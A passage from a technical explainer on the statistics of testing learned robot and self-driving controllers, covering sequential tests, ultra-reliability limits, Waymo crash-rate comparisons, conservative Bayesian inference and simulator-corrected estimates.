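Pairing helps here because both controllers tended to fail from the same starting states. The same totals could come from 14 pairs that favour A and six that favour B, in which case the p-value would be 0.12. The team should plan the paired analysis in advance, because choosing between the paired and unpaired tests after seeing the results would raise the chance of declaring one controller better when it isn't.

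The Toyota researchers used matched starting states on a large scale in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* to test whether training a robot on many tasks first makes it better at a particular one. They trained a network on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, then trained it further on one task at a time. They compared the resulting networks with others of the same architecture trained from scratch on each single task.

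The study covered 1,800 real trials and more than 47,000 simulated ones. On the real robots, each controller had 50 trials per task and condition. The evaluators ran the controllers in random order, without knowing which was which.

The broadly trained controller was significantly better on two of three short tasks that were part of its training. On five long new tasks, such as coring and slicing an apple, it was significantly better on two when the researchers counted complete successes, and better on four when they scored the share of steps completed. In simulation, it was significantly better on 3 of 16 familiar tasks under normal conditions and on 10 of 16 when the lighting, colours and textures changed.

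For most of the long tasks, even 50 pass-or-fail trials per controller were not enough to show which controller was better. The researchers warn that many robotics papers, which typically use fewer trials, may be measuring statistical noise. The researchers' own intervals do not account for variation between training runs.

### Graded scores and a test based on betting

The Toyota team used a sequential test for successes and failures. It had no such test for the share of steps completed, so it used a standard test of averages, which limits false positives only approximately. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) provides N-SCORE, a sequential test for any score between 0 and 1, including the share of steps completed.

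N-SCORE works like a series of bets. Imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets on the new controller in every pair of trials. After each pair, the gambler's money changes according to

new total = old total × [1 + s × (new controller's score − baseline's score)],

where s is the stake, a number between 0 and 1 that the gambler chooses before seeing the scores.

With a stake of 0.5 and scores of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the money grows by 50% if only the new controller succeeds, shrinks by 50% if only the baseline succeeds, and stays the same if both succeed or both fail. Seven wins without a loss turn $1 into $17, and eight turn it into $26. With graded scores, if the new controller completes six of eight steps and the baseline completes three, the money grows by 19%, even though both trials are failures.

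If the new controller is no better than the baseline, the bets don't favour the gambler, so their money can't grow on average. The chance of ever reaching $20 is then at most one in 20, a result called Ville's inequality. If the chance were higher, a gambler who stopped on reaching $20 would profit on average, which is impossible in a game without an advantage.

A team can therefore declare the new controller better as soon as the total reaches $20, with at most a 5% chance of a false positive. It can check the total after every pair of trials, stop if a motor breaks, and add more trials later. Unlike STEP, the test doesn't require a maximum number of trials to be set in advance.

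The stake affects only how quickly the test reaches a decision. A high stake makes the money grow faster during a run of wins but loses more when wins and losses alternate. With a stake of 0.5, for example, a win and a loss turn $1 into 75 cents. N-SCORE estimates the spread of both controllers' scores from earlier trials and chooses the stake that would make the money grow fastest. A poor estimate makes the test take more trials but doesn't increase false positives.

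Snyder and colleagues replayed the test on the Toyota results for five simulated and five real tasks.

| Total trials needed for both controllers | Five simulated tasks | Five real tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan | 2,000 | 500 |
| STEP, success or failure | 1,280 | 376 |
| N-SCORE, graded scores | 598 | 286 |

In simulation, N-SCORE with graded scores used 70% fewer trials than the fixed plan and 53% fewer than STEP. On the real robots, it used 43% fewer than the fixed plan and 24% fewer than STEP. For the apple-cutting task, STEP reached no decision after 50 trials of each controller, while N-SCORE reached one after 29.

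Most of this saving came from the graded scores. An older betting method using the same scores needed 604 simulated and 260 real trials, so it did slightly better than N-SCORE on the real robots. STEP remains the better choice when trials are scored only as success or failure. It needed an average of 95 trials on artificial data, compared with about 120 for N-SCORE.

A graded score can also rank controllers differently from their success rates. Suppose one controller always completes 60% of the steps, while another completes the whole task half the time and otherwise does nothing. The first has the higher average score, 60% against 50%, but never succeeds. A safety comparison would need a different score, such as miss distance.

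### Correcting for many comparisons

Comparing every pair of k controllers takes k(k − 1)/2 tests, or 15 for the six drone networks. Repeating these at four sites makes 60. If a team wants at most a 5% chance of any false positive, the Bonferroni correction requires a p-value below 0.05/60, or 0.0008, in each test. The CfC network's lead over the LSTM on the lawn would then no longer be significant, but its lead on the patio, 27 successes against 11, still would be, with a p-value of 0.0007.

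Whether error rates need correcting for multiple tests depends on the claim. In the simulated Octo comparison, the researchers claimed that one version was better on all three tasks. They allowed each test a 1% chance of error and added these up to 3%. But the claim required all three tests to succeed, so if the version was no better on one task, a false claim would have required an error in that task's test, which had at most a 1% chance. A claim that the version was better on at least one task would have needed the correction.

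The Toyota team corrected for comparing several controllers within each task, but not for testing many tasks. If three controllers were equally good on all 16 familiar simulated tasks, the chance of finding at least one false difference could reach 56%. The broadly trained controller did significantly worse than the single-task one on one task under normal conditions and on one under changed conditions. In the normal case, the robot barely moved in 89 of 200 trials, which points to a real fault. In the changed case, the researchers found no distinctive pattern of failure, so chance is a more plausible explanation.

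Even without multiple tests, more than 5% of declared winners can be false under a 5% error limit. Suppose a team tries 100 changes to its controller, and ten are real improvements. A test with 80% power will detect eight of them, but it will also declare 5% of the 90 useless changes, or four or five, to be winners. More than a third of the declared winners are then false. The main theorem in *Beyond Binary Success*, as printed, limits this share of false winners, but its proof supports only the usual limit on false positives.

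### The better controller may still be unsafe

In the simulated cube-stacking task, STEP correctly identified the better controller, but that controller still failed 97% of the time. The CfC network clearly won the drone comparison on the lawn, but with four failures in 40 flights, the 95% upper bound on its failure probability is 21%.

Test conditions that make a comparison efficient can also make the success rates uninformative. The Toyota researchers tried to make their tasks hard enough that controllers would succeed about half the time, because differences are easier to see at that rate than when every controller nearly always succeeds or fails. They point out that a broader range of starting states could easily have changed the success rates.

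A sequential test tends to stop when the leading controller has had a lucky run, so that controller's observed success rate is likely to be too high. Stopping early also leaves few trials for estimating its reliability. The spill comparison could have stopped after eight trials under each condition. Even if eight trials had been planned in advance and all had succeeded, the upper bound on the failure probability would be 31%. The winner therefore still needs a separate test.

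## Very low failure rates and the amount of testing they need

Most teams will never run the roughly 3,000 failure-free trials needed to support a failure probability of at most 0.1%. People expect much lower failure rates from aircraft and cars. A common target for aircraft systems is less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, and American drivers cover about 90 million miles for every death. Two papers published in 1993 argued that no practical amount of testing can show that complex software meets the aviation target. Their calculations treat the program as a black box, so they apply equally to learned controllers.

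### One failure in a billion hours

The aviation target is less extreme than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that if a system only just meets the target, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Each aircraft also has many critical systems, so the chance that at least one of them fails somewhere in the fleet is higher.

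Supporting a failure rate of one per billion hours with 95% confidence takes 3.0 billion hours without a failure, by the zero-failure formula. One aircraft flying day and night would need about 342,000 years, and 1,000 aircraft would need 342 years.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculate how long testers would wait for a single failure. Their example system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, or one failure per 10 billion hours. The expected wait is 1.14 million years with one copy of the system on test, 114,000 years with ten copies and 114 years with 10,000. They add that cost rarely allows more than ten copies, and that one failure would still give a very poor estimate of the rate.

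Engineers normally repair faults as they find them, but extrapolating from the improvement may mislead them because faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, leaving the rare ones for later. In Littlewood and Strigini's figures for a military-style command and control program, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite a study of large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

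Butler and Finelli extrapolated how the failure rates of six experimental programs fell as engineers removed bugs. One program would reach the stricter target of one failure per 10 billion hours after engineers removed 23 bugs, but finding the last of these would take an expected 340,000 years. For the other five programs, finding the last bug needed to reach the target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

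A repair can also introduce a new fault. This is a particular concern with learned controllers, because retraining can change a network's behaviour in situations unrelated to the original fault.

Regulators have dealt with the problem by relying on other evidence. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the billion-hour target excluded software faults, and the guidelines for certifying aircraft software gave no numerical limit because no available method could justify one. The guidelines described good development practice instead. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, an industrial safety standard, highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest safety level but also states that such testing can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

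Littlewood and Strigini (2011) look back on the debate in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and deny that they had set a fixed limit on what anyone can prove. The limit depends on the system and the available evidence. Faster computers now allow far more simulated testing, for example, although the result then depends on the test setup being correct. Requirements have also become stricter. The protection system of one British nuclear reactor had to fail at most once in 10 million demands, while the limit for a later design was once in a billion.

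### What a clean record predicts

Instead of a confidence bound, Littlewood and Strigini prefer to calculate the chance that a system with a clean record will keep working. Suppose failures occur at a constant but unknown rate of λ per hour. A flat prior treats all values of λ as equally plausible before the test. A system with rate λ completes t hours without a failure with probability e^(−λt), so after t clean hours, the plausibility of each rate is proportional to e^(−λt). Multiplying by t makes the total probability equal to 1. The chance of surviving another s hours is then the average of e^(−λs) over all possible rates:

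∫ (from 0 to ∞) e^(−λs) × t × e^(−λt) dλ = t / (t + s).

If s equals t, the result is 1/2. A system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000, but only a 0.1% chance of running for another million. Testers would need to see a billion hours without a failure before the system had an even chance of running for another billion.

The flat prior is unrealistic, since it gives a rate between 10 and 11 failures an hour as much weight as one between 0 and 1. Littlewood and Strigini therefore also ask how much an engineer must already trust a system to conclude, after 1,000 hours without a failure, that it has an even chance of surviving a million. In one of their examples, the engineer must have given it a 45.8% chance before the test. The test added only 4.2 percentage points, so nearly all the confidence came from the prior.

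### How many miles it takes to match human drivers

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars at the research organisation RAND. In 2013, the US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. Let F be the chance of a death in any one mile. The number of miles n needed to support this rate with 95% confidence, if nobody dies, satisfies

(1 − F)^n = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − F) ≈ 3.0 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million.

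A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover the roughly 275 million miles needed without a death. Injuries and crashes are much more common than deaths, so the same calculation gives 3.9 million miles without a reported injury, or 1.6 million without a reported crash.

Those 275 million miles would only support the claim that the cars are no worse than human drivers. To show that they are better, their death count has to fall clearly below the human one. If the human rate is H and the cars' true rate is λ, the expected gap after n miles is (H − λ) × n, while the cars' count typically varies by √(λ × n). For 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, the gap must be 1.645 + 0.842 = 2.487 times this variation. Solving for n gives

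n = λ × (2.487 / (H − λ))².

For cars that are 20% safer than human drivers, the test needs 11 billion miles, which would take the 100-car fleet about 500 years. About 99 people would die during the test, compared with 124 at the human rate. For cars that are 5% safer, Kalra and Paddock calculate that the test needs 215 billion miles.

These figures are based on a known, constant human fatality rate, but that rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. Comparing the cars against a changing and uncertain rate would take even more driving. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove the safety of their cars by test-driving them before release. Developers could still learn from the cars' record after release, when the fleet is much larger.

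### What Waymo's driverless miles have established

When Kalra and Paddock wrote their report, Google's self-driving project had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. The project later became Waymo, which has now collected enough driving data to answer some of their questions.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers, studied Waymo's driverless trips in four cities from 2021 to 2024 (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). The cars drove about 50 million miles and had 64 crashes serious enough that a person would probably have reported them to the police, or 1.28 per million miles. Smart Cities Dive gives the corresponding human rate as 4.06, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower.

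Chance cannot explain this difference. At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have had about 203 crashes, and the 95% interval for their actual rate is only 0.99 to 1.63 crashes per million miles.

The comparison depends more on which crashes the researchers chose to count. Companies must report far more minor incidents than most human drivers do, so the IIHS researchers read the crash reports and kept the ones they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Across all companies, including trips with a safety driver, they kept 159 of 736 crashes. Waymo's advantage would disappear only if they had wrongly excluded about 139 of its driverless crashes, almost a quarter of all the crashes they excluded. That seems unlikely, but smaller errors could change the 68% figure.

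The results also varied by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, but Waymo had only begun limited operation there in 2024, and the sample was too small to show whether its cars were better or worse.

More driving has since settled the question for injuries in Austin. Waymo reports 271.3 million driverless miles in five areas through June 2026, of which 21.1 million were in Austin. Its cars there had 0.52 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 84% below the human benchmark of 3.25. Across all five areas, Waymo's analysis gives these results:

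| Outcome | Crashes expected at the human rate | Waymo crashes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | about 437 | about 80 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | −95% |

Waymo did the analysis itself, but it used crash reports that companies must file with the US road-safety regulator, and other researchers can download the data. Waymo adjusts the human benchmarks for the parts of each city where its cars drive, and raises the injury benchmark to account for unreported crashes.

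Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) cites critics who object that the human benchmark includes old cars and distracted drivers, and who argue that the comparison may mainly show the value of automatic emergency braking. An insurance study that Waymo cites partly addresses this objection. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than cars from model years 2018 to 2021, close to its 92% advantage over cars of all ages.

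The results apply only to the conditions in which Waymo drove. The main comparison excludes freeways, and none of the five areas has much snow. According to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026), Waymo paused its freeway service in May 2026 to improve how its cars handle construction sites. Its record on city streets could not have ruled out such a problem.

The IIHS study *Rise of the machines* also warns in its abstract that its results apply only to the vehicles studied. Of the companies studied, only Waymo had published its driverless mileage, so the researchers couldn't calculate crash rates for the others. The study adds that reading each crash report by hand will become impractical as fleets grow.

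### Which severities remain uncertain

Serious injuries are so rare that the evidence is weak in some cities, though it is strong overall. Waymo's total of three crashes has a 95% interval of about 0.6 to 8.8, which corresponds to a reduction of 85% to 99% from the comparison figure of 58. Waymo lists a crash's severity as unknown until it has the police report, so a few missing reports could double the count, although it would still be far below 58.

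Waymo had no serious-injury crashes in three of the five areas. As with Tesla's zeros, the strength of this evidence depends on how many crashes were expected:

| Area | Driverless miles | Serious crashes expected at the human rate | Chance of none at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 10.1 | 0.004% |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 3.6 | 2.8% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 1.9 | 15% |

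The results for some types of crash are also uncertain. Waymo's cars were in nine head-on crashes in which an airbag deployed, compared with 13 expected, a difference that chance could easily produce. By contrast, they were in 12 such crashes at intersections, compared with 241 expected.

Waymo gives no separate result for deaths because its cars haven't driven far enough to produce a statistically significant one. Their total mileage is close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but that figure assumes no deaths. In September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit him. Even if this were the only death in the record, the 95% upper bound would be 1.75 deaths per 100 million miles, well above the national rate of 1.09. The national rate also includes freeways and country roads, so a fair comparison would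 need a separate rate for city streets.

The motorcyclist's death also raises the question of blame, because Waymo counts every crash that involves contact with its cars, whoever caused it. This avoids disputes over fault, but it means the rate of fatal crashes can never reach zero while other people share the road.

### Pooling miles across software versions

Waymo's 271 million miles come from many versions of its software and several generations of hardware. The company pools these miles because splitting the record would leave too few crashes in each part. It also points out that most of the miles are recent, since the fleet has grown quickly, and that safety researchers routinely pool different manufacturers' versions of a technology such as automatic braking.

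Pooling is reasonable for estimating how Waymo's cars have affected road safety so far. But as with Tesla's fleet, the average may not describe the current version. Applying it to that version requires assuming that updates rarely make the controller much worse.

The fleet's own crash counts can test this belief for common events but not for rare ones. Suppose an update doubles the rate of crashes with a reported injury, from 0.67 to 1.34 per million miles. The new version would have to drive about 14 million miles to give an 80% chance of detecting the change. Detecting a doubling in the rate of serious-injury crashes would take about 800 million miles, three times as many as Waymo's cars have driven.

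A pooled average can hide such a change for a long time. If a new version were five times as dangerous as its predecessors and had driven 21 million of the 271 million miles, the overall rate would rise by only about 30%.

Waymo answers that it tests each candidate version against set criteria before release, and that the fleet's record shows whether this process works. The record is then evidence about how the company produces software rather than about a particular program. This is a sensible use of the record, but the process can also change, and one bad release might not follow the pattern of earlier ones.

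### Conservative Bayesian inference

Engineers often have reasons to trust a controller before road testing begins, such as the record of earlier versions or an analysis of its design. An ordinary Bayesian calculation can include this knowledge, but it requires a complete prior distribution, and few people can say how plausible they find every possible failure rate. Strigini, Zhao, Littlewood, Bishop, Povyakalo and others have developed a method called conservative Bayesian inference, which needs only one or two prior beliefs and uses the least favourable of all the distributions that fit them.

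Suppose a team believes, with probability θ, that the failure rate is no higher than some very low value ε. It wants to claim that the rate is no higher than a less demanding limit p. Among the rates that fit the team's belief, a clean record is least likely at ε itself, so the worst case puts the whole probability θ there. Among the rates that break the claim, a clean record is most likely just above p, so the worst case puts the remaining 1 − θ there. After n clean miles, Bayes' theorem gives

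probability that the claim is true ≥ θe^(−εn) / [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)].

Take p as 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and ε as a tenth of that. The number of clean miles needed to make the claim 95% probable depends heavily on θ:

| Belief beforehand that the rate is at most ε | Clean miles needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 76 million |
| 50% | 300 million |
| 10% | 524 million |

A team that starts with 90% confidence needs little more than a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles. A team that starts with 50% needs slightly more than 275 million, because the method uses the most pessimistic assumptions about everything the team hasn't specified. The comparison is approximate because a 95% probability differs from a 95% confidence bound.

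The formula applies only when testing has produced no failures. After a single failure, the least favourable distribution assigns the probability θ to a failure rate of zero. The failure rules out that rate, so the guaranteed probability drops to zero. To get a useful result, the team also has to state the lowest failure rate it considers possible.

### Releasing a controller gradually

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini applied this approach to the common practice of starting with a small fleet and expanding it as long as nothing goes wrong. They call this bootstrapping confidence. The team needs to know only whether the next stage is likely to be free of failures, which is a more modest requirement than knowing whether the failure rate meets a final target.

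Suppose the team believes with probability θ that the controller's failure rate is practically zero. If it isn't, the rate could be anything. Let x be the chance that a controller with this unknown rate would have survived all the driving so far, and let m be the length of the next stage divided by the distance already driven. The chance that the next stage is free of failures is then

[θ + (1 − θ) × x^(1 + m)] / [θ + (1 − θ) × x].

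The team doesn't know x, so it uses the value that makes the result smallest. If x is close to 0, a faulty controller would almost certainly have failed already. If x is close to 1, the failure rate is so low that the next stage is probably safe too. The result is therefore smallest at some value of x in between, which limits how low it can be.

| Belief beforehand in a practically zero rate | Next stage one tenth as long as the record | Equally long | Ten times as long |
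|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97.4% | 82.8% | 59.6% |
| 90% | 99.6% | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| 99% | 99.96% | 99.7% | 99.3% |
| Flat prior, for comparison | 90.9% | 50% | 9.1% |

With a 90% prior belief, a fleet that has driven 1 million miles safely has at least a 97.4% chance of driving the next million safely. If the fleet expands tenfold before anyone reviews the record, that minimum falls to 92.7%. Expanding in small steps limits the risk at each stage and gives the team a chance to stop.

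No earlier record supports the first stage, so its guarantee is only θ. A team can make failures at this stage less harmful by driving slowly or keeping a safety driver on board. The calculation also assumes that the controller and its operating conditions stay the same. A new city, a freeway or a major software update can partly or wholly invalidate the earlier record.

The starting belief also needs a justification. Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper gives a formula for basing it partly on the development process's track record. If all n of the process's previous products met the very strict target, and every possible success rate seemed equally plausible at first, the chance that the next product meets it is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Justifying a 90% belief would take eight such products, and a 99% belief would take 98. Few developers have even one learned controller with a record long enough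 to show that it met the target.

Design analysis can add to the evidence from testing. In their 2011 paper, Littlewood and Strigini argue that good practice and mathematical proof are mainly evidence that a program has no faults at all, not that it has a particular low failure rate. Believing that a program has no faults may be reasonable when it is small and precisely specified, but this is much harder to defend for a large network that drives in open traffic, where nobody can fully specify the correct behaviour.

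### A simpler backup system

Engineers can also avoid requiring such a low failure rate from any one program. Littlewood and Strigini cite draft British guidance for nuclear plants that told assessors never to assume that safety software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needs a lower probability of an accident must have a separate safety system.

For a car, the backup could be a simple emergency brake with its own sensor. Suppose the learned controller makes a dangerous mistake once every 1,000 hours, and the brake fails to prevent a crash one time in 1,000. If the two fail independently, the car crashes once every 1,000 × 1,000 = 1 million hours. Testing the complete car to this level would take 3 million hours without a crash. Testing the parts separately would take about 3,000 hours without a dangerous mistake for the controller and 3,000 successful stops for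 the brake.

This saving depends on the brake's failures being independent of the controller's mistakes. Suppose 10% of the controller's mistakes happen in dense fog, where the brake's sensor misses half of all obstacles. The brake then fails after 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 0.1%, or about 5.1%, of the controller's mistakes, and the car crashes about once every 20,000 hours, 51 times as often as in the first calculation. Testers who tried the brake mostly in clear weather would barely notice the problem. They need to test it in the situations where the controller fails.

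Littlewood and Strigini explain why it is hard to prevent two programs from failing together, even if separate teams develop them without any contact. Some situations are difficult for any system, so if one program fails, the situation was probably a hard one, and the other program is more likely than usual to fail too. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 independently written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

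Butler and Finelli calculate the effect of this assumption for three programs that run once a second and vote on each output. Each program fails once in a million runs. If the programs fail independently, the chance of a system failure in an hour is about one in 93 million. Without that assumption, the chance could be anything from zero to about 1%.

Testing is unlikely to show whether the programs fail independently. In another of their examples, each of two programs fails once in 100,000 hours, so independence would imply a joint failure about once in 10 billion hours. Even if joint failures happened 1,000 times as often, once in 10 million hours, testers who ran the system for 100 years would have a 92% chance of seeing none.

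One way around this problem is a backup simple enough to analyse completely. Let q be the probability that the backup has any design fault. A backup without a fault never fails, and in the worst case a faulty one fails every time the controller makes a dangerous mistake. The expected crash rate is then at most q times the controller's rate of dangerous mistakes. If the controller makes one such mistake every 1,000 hours and q is 1%, the expected rate is at most one crash every 100,000 hours.

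This is ten times worse than the result for independent failures, but it still holds if some situations are hard for both systems, because a faultless backup handles those too. It requires the team to be 99% sure that the backup is faultless, and the team's doubts about the backup must not be connected to its doubts about the controller. A mathematical proof can support the belief that the backup is faultless, but it applies to a formal description of the brake and its surroundings, so it doesn't cover fog if the description leaves fog out.

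## Adding evidence from simulation, chosen hard cases and near misses

A team that can run only a few dozen real trials can add evidence by running the controller thousands of times in simulation, testing dangerous situations more often than they occur in use, or measuring how close each successful run came to failure. Each method can reduce the number of real trials needed to support a claim, but relies on an assumption that those trials can't fully check.

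### Correcting a simulator with matched real trials

Simulators reproduce friction, lighting and sensor errors imperfectly, so a simulated success rate is wrong by an unknown amount. The J-turn simulator, for example, matched the real car's rotation but not its sideways acceleration. Running more simulations makes the estimated success rate more precise but does not remove this error.

Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method that estimates the error and removes it. The team draws a large set of cases from the operating conditions and simulates them all. It also runs a few of them, chosen at random, on the real machine. The estimate of the real success rate is

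average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score) on the matched cases.

Suppose a controller succeeds in 90% of 10,000 simulated cases. On 20 matched cases, it succeeds in 16 real runs (0.80) and 19 simulated ones (0.95). The real success rate is 0.15 lower than the simulated rate on these cases, so the corrected estimate is 0.90 − 0.15 = 0.75. This is lower than the 0.80 from the real trials because the matched cases seem to have been easier than average, with a simulated success rate of 0.95 instead of 0.90.

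The correction is worthwhile only if the simulator tends to fail in the same cases as the real machine. The real trials alone give a standard error of 8.9 percentage points. If the one simulated failure was also a real failure, the simulator and reality disagreed in three of the 20 cases, and the correction lowers the standard error to 8.0 points. If the simulated failure came in a case where the real run succeeded, they disagreed in five cases and the standard error rises to 10.7 points, so the team would have done better to ignore the simulator.

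In general, the difference between real and simulated scores has to vary less than the real scores do. If both sets of scores have variance σ² and their correlation is ρ, the difference has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ). This is smaller than σ² only if ρ is above 0.5.

Many published correlations do not measure how well a simulator predicts individual runs. Gao and colleagues point out that the results for WorldEval, a learned simulator, compare the average scores of four controllers on each task. A simulator can rank the controllers correctly without predicting which runs will succeed.

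### Measured savings on a robot arm

In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) tested the method on a robot arm that picks up and puts down objects. They gathered about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and generated a 3D model of each from a single photograph. For the extra simulations, they used more than 2,100 models from an existing library.

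They tested two controllers. The first, a Diffusion Policy network, had learned from 200 demonstrations of putting a tomato on a plate, and they tested how well it handled other objects. The second, the general-purpose controller π0, had received extra training on seven objects, with 40 demonstrations of each. In real runs, they gave partial credit, such as 0.5 for a successful grasp, and a score of 1 for completing the task.

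To make simulated and real runs agree more closely, the researchers used the same random seed for both and, for each real starting position, averaged 20 simulated runs from slightly different positions. Each analysis used 60 matched cases, and the results are averages over 100 random selections of those cases.

| Controller and starting positions | Correlation | Average real score | Variance of real scores | Variance of real minus simulated scores | Real trials saved |
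|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy, five positions | 0.70 | 0.246 | 0.104 | 0.054 | over 25% |
| π0, four positions | 0.59 | 0.825 | 0.138 | 0.090 | over 20% |
| π0, three easier positions | −0.05 | 0.983 | 0.014 | 0.029 | none |

For Diffusion Policy, 700 extra simulations narrowed the 90% interval from 0.187 to 0.16. The test used 60 objects, and the real robot had tried each one from five positions, for a total of 300 real runs.

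The researchers ran up to 50,000 simulations for π0 by reusing library objects, but their main method gained almost nothing beyond 5,000. The remaining uncertainty came from the 60 matched cases.

The extra objects may also have biased the estimate. From four positions, π0's simulated score averaged 0.820 on models of the real objects but 0.772 on the library objects, which suggests the library objects were harder. The correction then moves the estimate from 0.825 to about 0.78, even though the real robot never handled those objects. The method assumes that the matched and extra cases come from the same operating conditions. Badithela and colleagues acknowledge that no large collection of real objects with matching 3D models exists yet.

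A narrower interval can be less reliable. The researchers also compared two simulator settings, treating one as reality so that they could calculate the true average. As they added simulations, the intervals from a competing method, based on control variates, became less likely to include the true average.

### Why the correction helps little with rare failures

The three easier starting positions most resemble a safety test, because π0 rarely failed from them. The simulator did not usefully predict which real runs would fail, and adding simulations did not narrow the interval.

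A short calculation shows why this is hard to avoid. Let s be the probability that a simulated run fails, and d the probability that the real run fails in a case where the simulated one succeeds. Every real failure either coincides with a simulated failure or is one of these disagreements, so the real failure probability satisfies

p ≤ s + d.

A million simulated runs without a failure can make the bound on s, the failure probability in simulation, negligible. But only matched trials provide evidence about d, the probability that simulation and reality disagree, and n matched trials without a disagreement give an upper bound on d of about 3/n. If 40 matched trials all succeed in both settings, the bound on d is 7.2%, the same as the bound on failure probability that the 40 real trials would give without the simulator. To support a failure probability of at most 1%, the team still needs about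 299 real trials.

A team that claims less than this from a simulator assumes that the simulator rarely misses a real failure. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, warn that even small errors in a model of the sensors, the vehicle or its surroundings can greatly affect the results. They reviewed many ways to reduce road testing for driver assistance and self-driving systems and found that none could fully replace it.

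### Drawing dangerous cases more often

In simulation or on a test track, a team can make dangerous situations more common than they are in ordinary use and then correct for the change. Statisticians call this importance sampling. Let P(x) be the probability of case x in ordinary use and q(x) its probability in the test. If fᵢ is 1 when run i fails and 0 when it succeeds, the estimated failure probability in ordinary use is

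p ≈ (1/n) × Σ fᵢ × P(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ).

The ratio P(x)/q(x) is the weight of a run. If a situation is 1,000 times as common in the test as in use, each failure in it counts as a thousandth of a failure. A test with 100 failures in 1,000 runs, each with a weight of 0.001, gives an estimated failure rate of 100 × 0.001 / 1,000, or one in 10,000. The standard error is about 10% of the estimate. It would take about a million ordinary runs to get the same precision.

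The weights can also be large. If abrupt cut-ins happen on one trip in 1,000, but a team includes one in half of its 1,000 simulated trips, those trips each have a weight of 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002, and the rest have a weight of about 2. With 125 collisions in the 500 cut-in trips, the estimate is 125 × 0.002 / 1,000, or one collision in 4,000 trips. A single collision on an ordinary trip would add 2 / 1,000, eight times as much as the 125 cut-in collisions combined. Even if the 500 ordinary trips are free of collisions, the upper bound on the collision rate for ordinary trips is still 0.6%.

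The test must also give every possible failure some chance of occurring. If it never includes fog, failures in fog cannot affect the estimate, however many runs the team adds. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) describes one way to choose the test distribution, by finding the most likely case in each dangerous region and sampling around all of these cases. The method requires knowing where the dangerous regions are.

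Long runs cause another problem, because the weight of a run is the product of the weights of its steps. A run of 100 steps has a weight of about 14,000 if each step has a weight of 1.1, but about 0.00003 if each has a weight of 0.9. A few runs can then determine almost the whole estimate. This also makes it difficult to reweight flights with noise added to every image. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* describes importance sampling as severely inefficient in complex traffic for the same reason.

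### Accelerated traffic tests from 2021 and 2023

Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, reduced the problem by changing the simulated traffic only at selected moments. The rest of the time, the other vehicles behave as usual, so those steps have a weight of 1.

In a 2023 follow-up, *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to set, moment by moment, the probability that the most threatening nearby vehicle makes a dangerous move. Most moments in traffic are harmless, and the network learns nothing about crashes from them, so the researchers trained it only on moments that could soon lead to a crash. On a simulated two-lane highway, this removed 99.8% of the time steps.

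The driving program under test crashed in 0.32% of 3.15 million short runs in this more dangerous traffic. In ordinary simulated traffic, it crashed about once in 6 million runs. After weighting, the two estimates agreed. The ordinary-traffic test had 234 million runs but only about 37 crashes, so an error of up to about a third could have gone undetected.

To estimate the crash rate to within 30% with 90% confidence, the new method needed an average of 91,000 runs instead of 190 million. For 25 km trips on a three-lane highway, it needed 1,800 runs instead of 1.7 million.

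The researchers then drove a real Lincoln, running the open-source driving software Autoware, among virtual cars on two test tracks. They reached the same precision after 156 runs on a highway track and 117 on an urban one. Testing in ordinary traffic would have taken more than 20 million runs for each. With so few runs, however, a rare type of crash with a large weight may not have occurred, and the calculated precision would not reflect it.

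The results also depend on the traffic model. If dangerous cut-ins are a third as common in the model as on real roads, the estimated rate of crashes caused by cut-ins will be a third of the true rate. The study varied road layouts and the movements of other vehicles but not the weather. Because the other cars were virtual, it could not test how well the Lincoln's sensors would detect physical ones.

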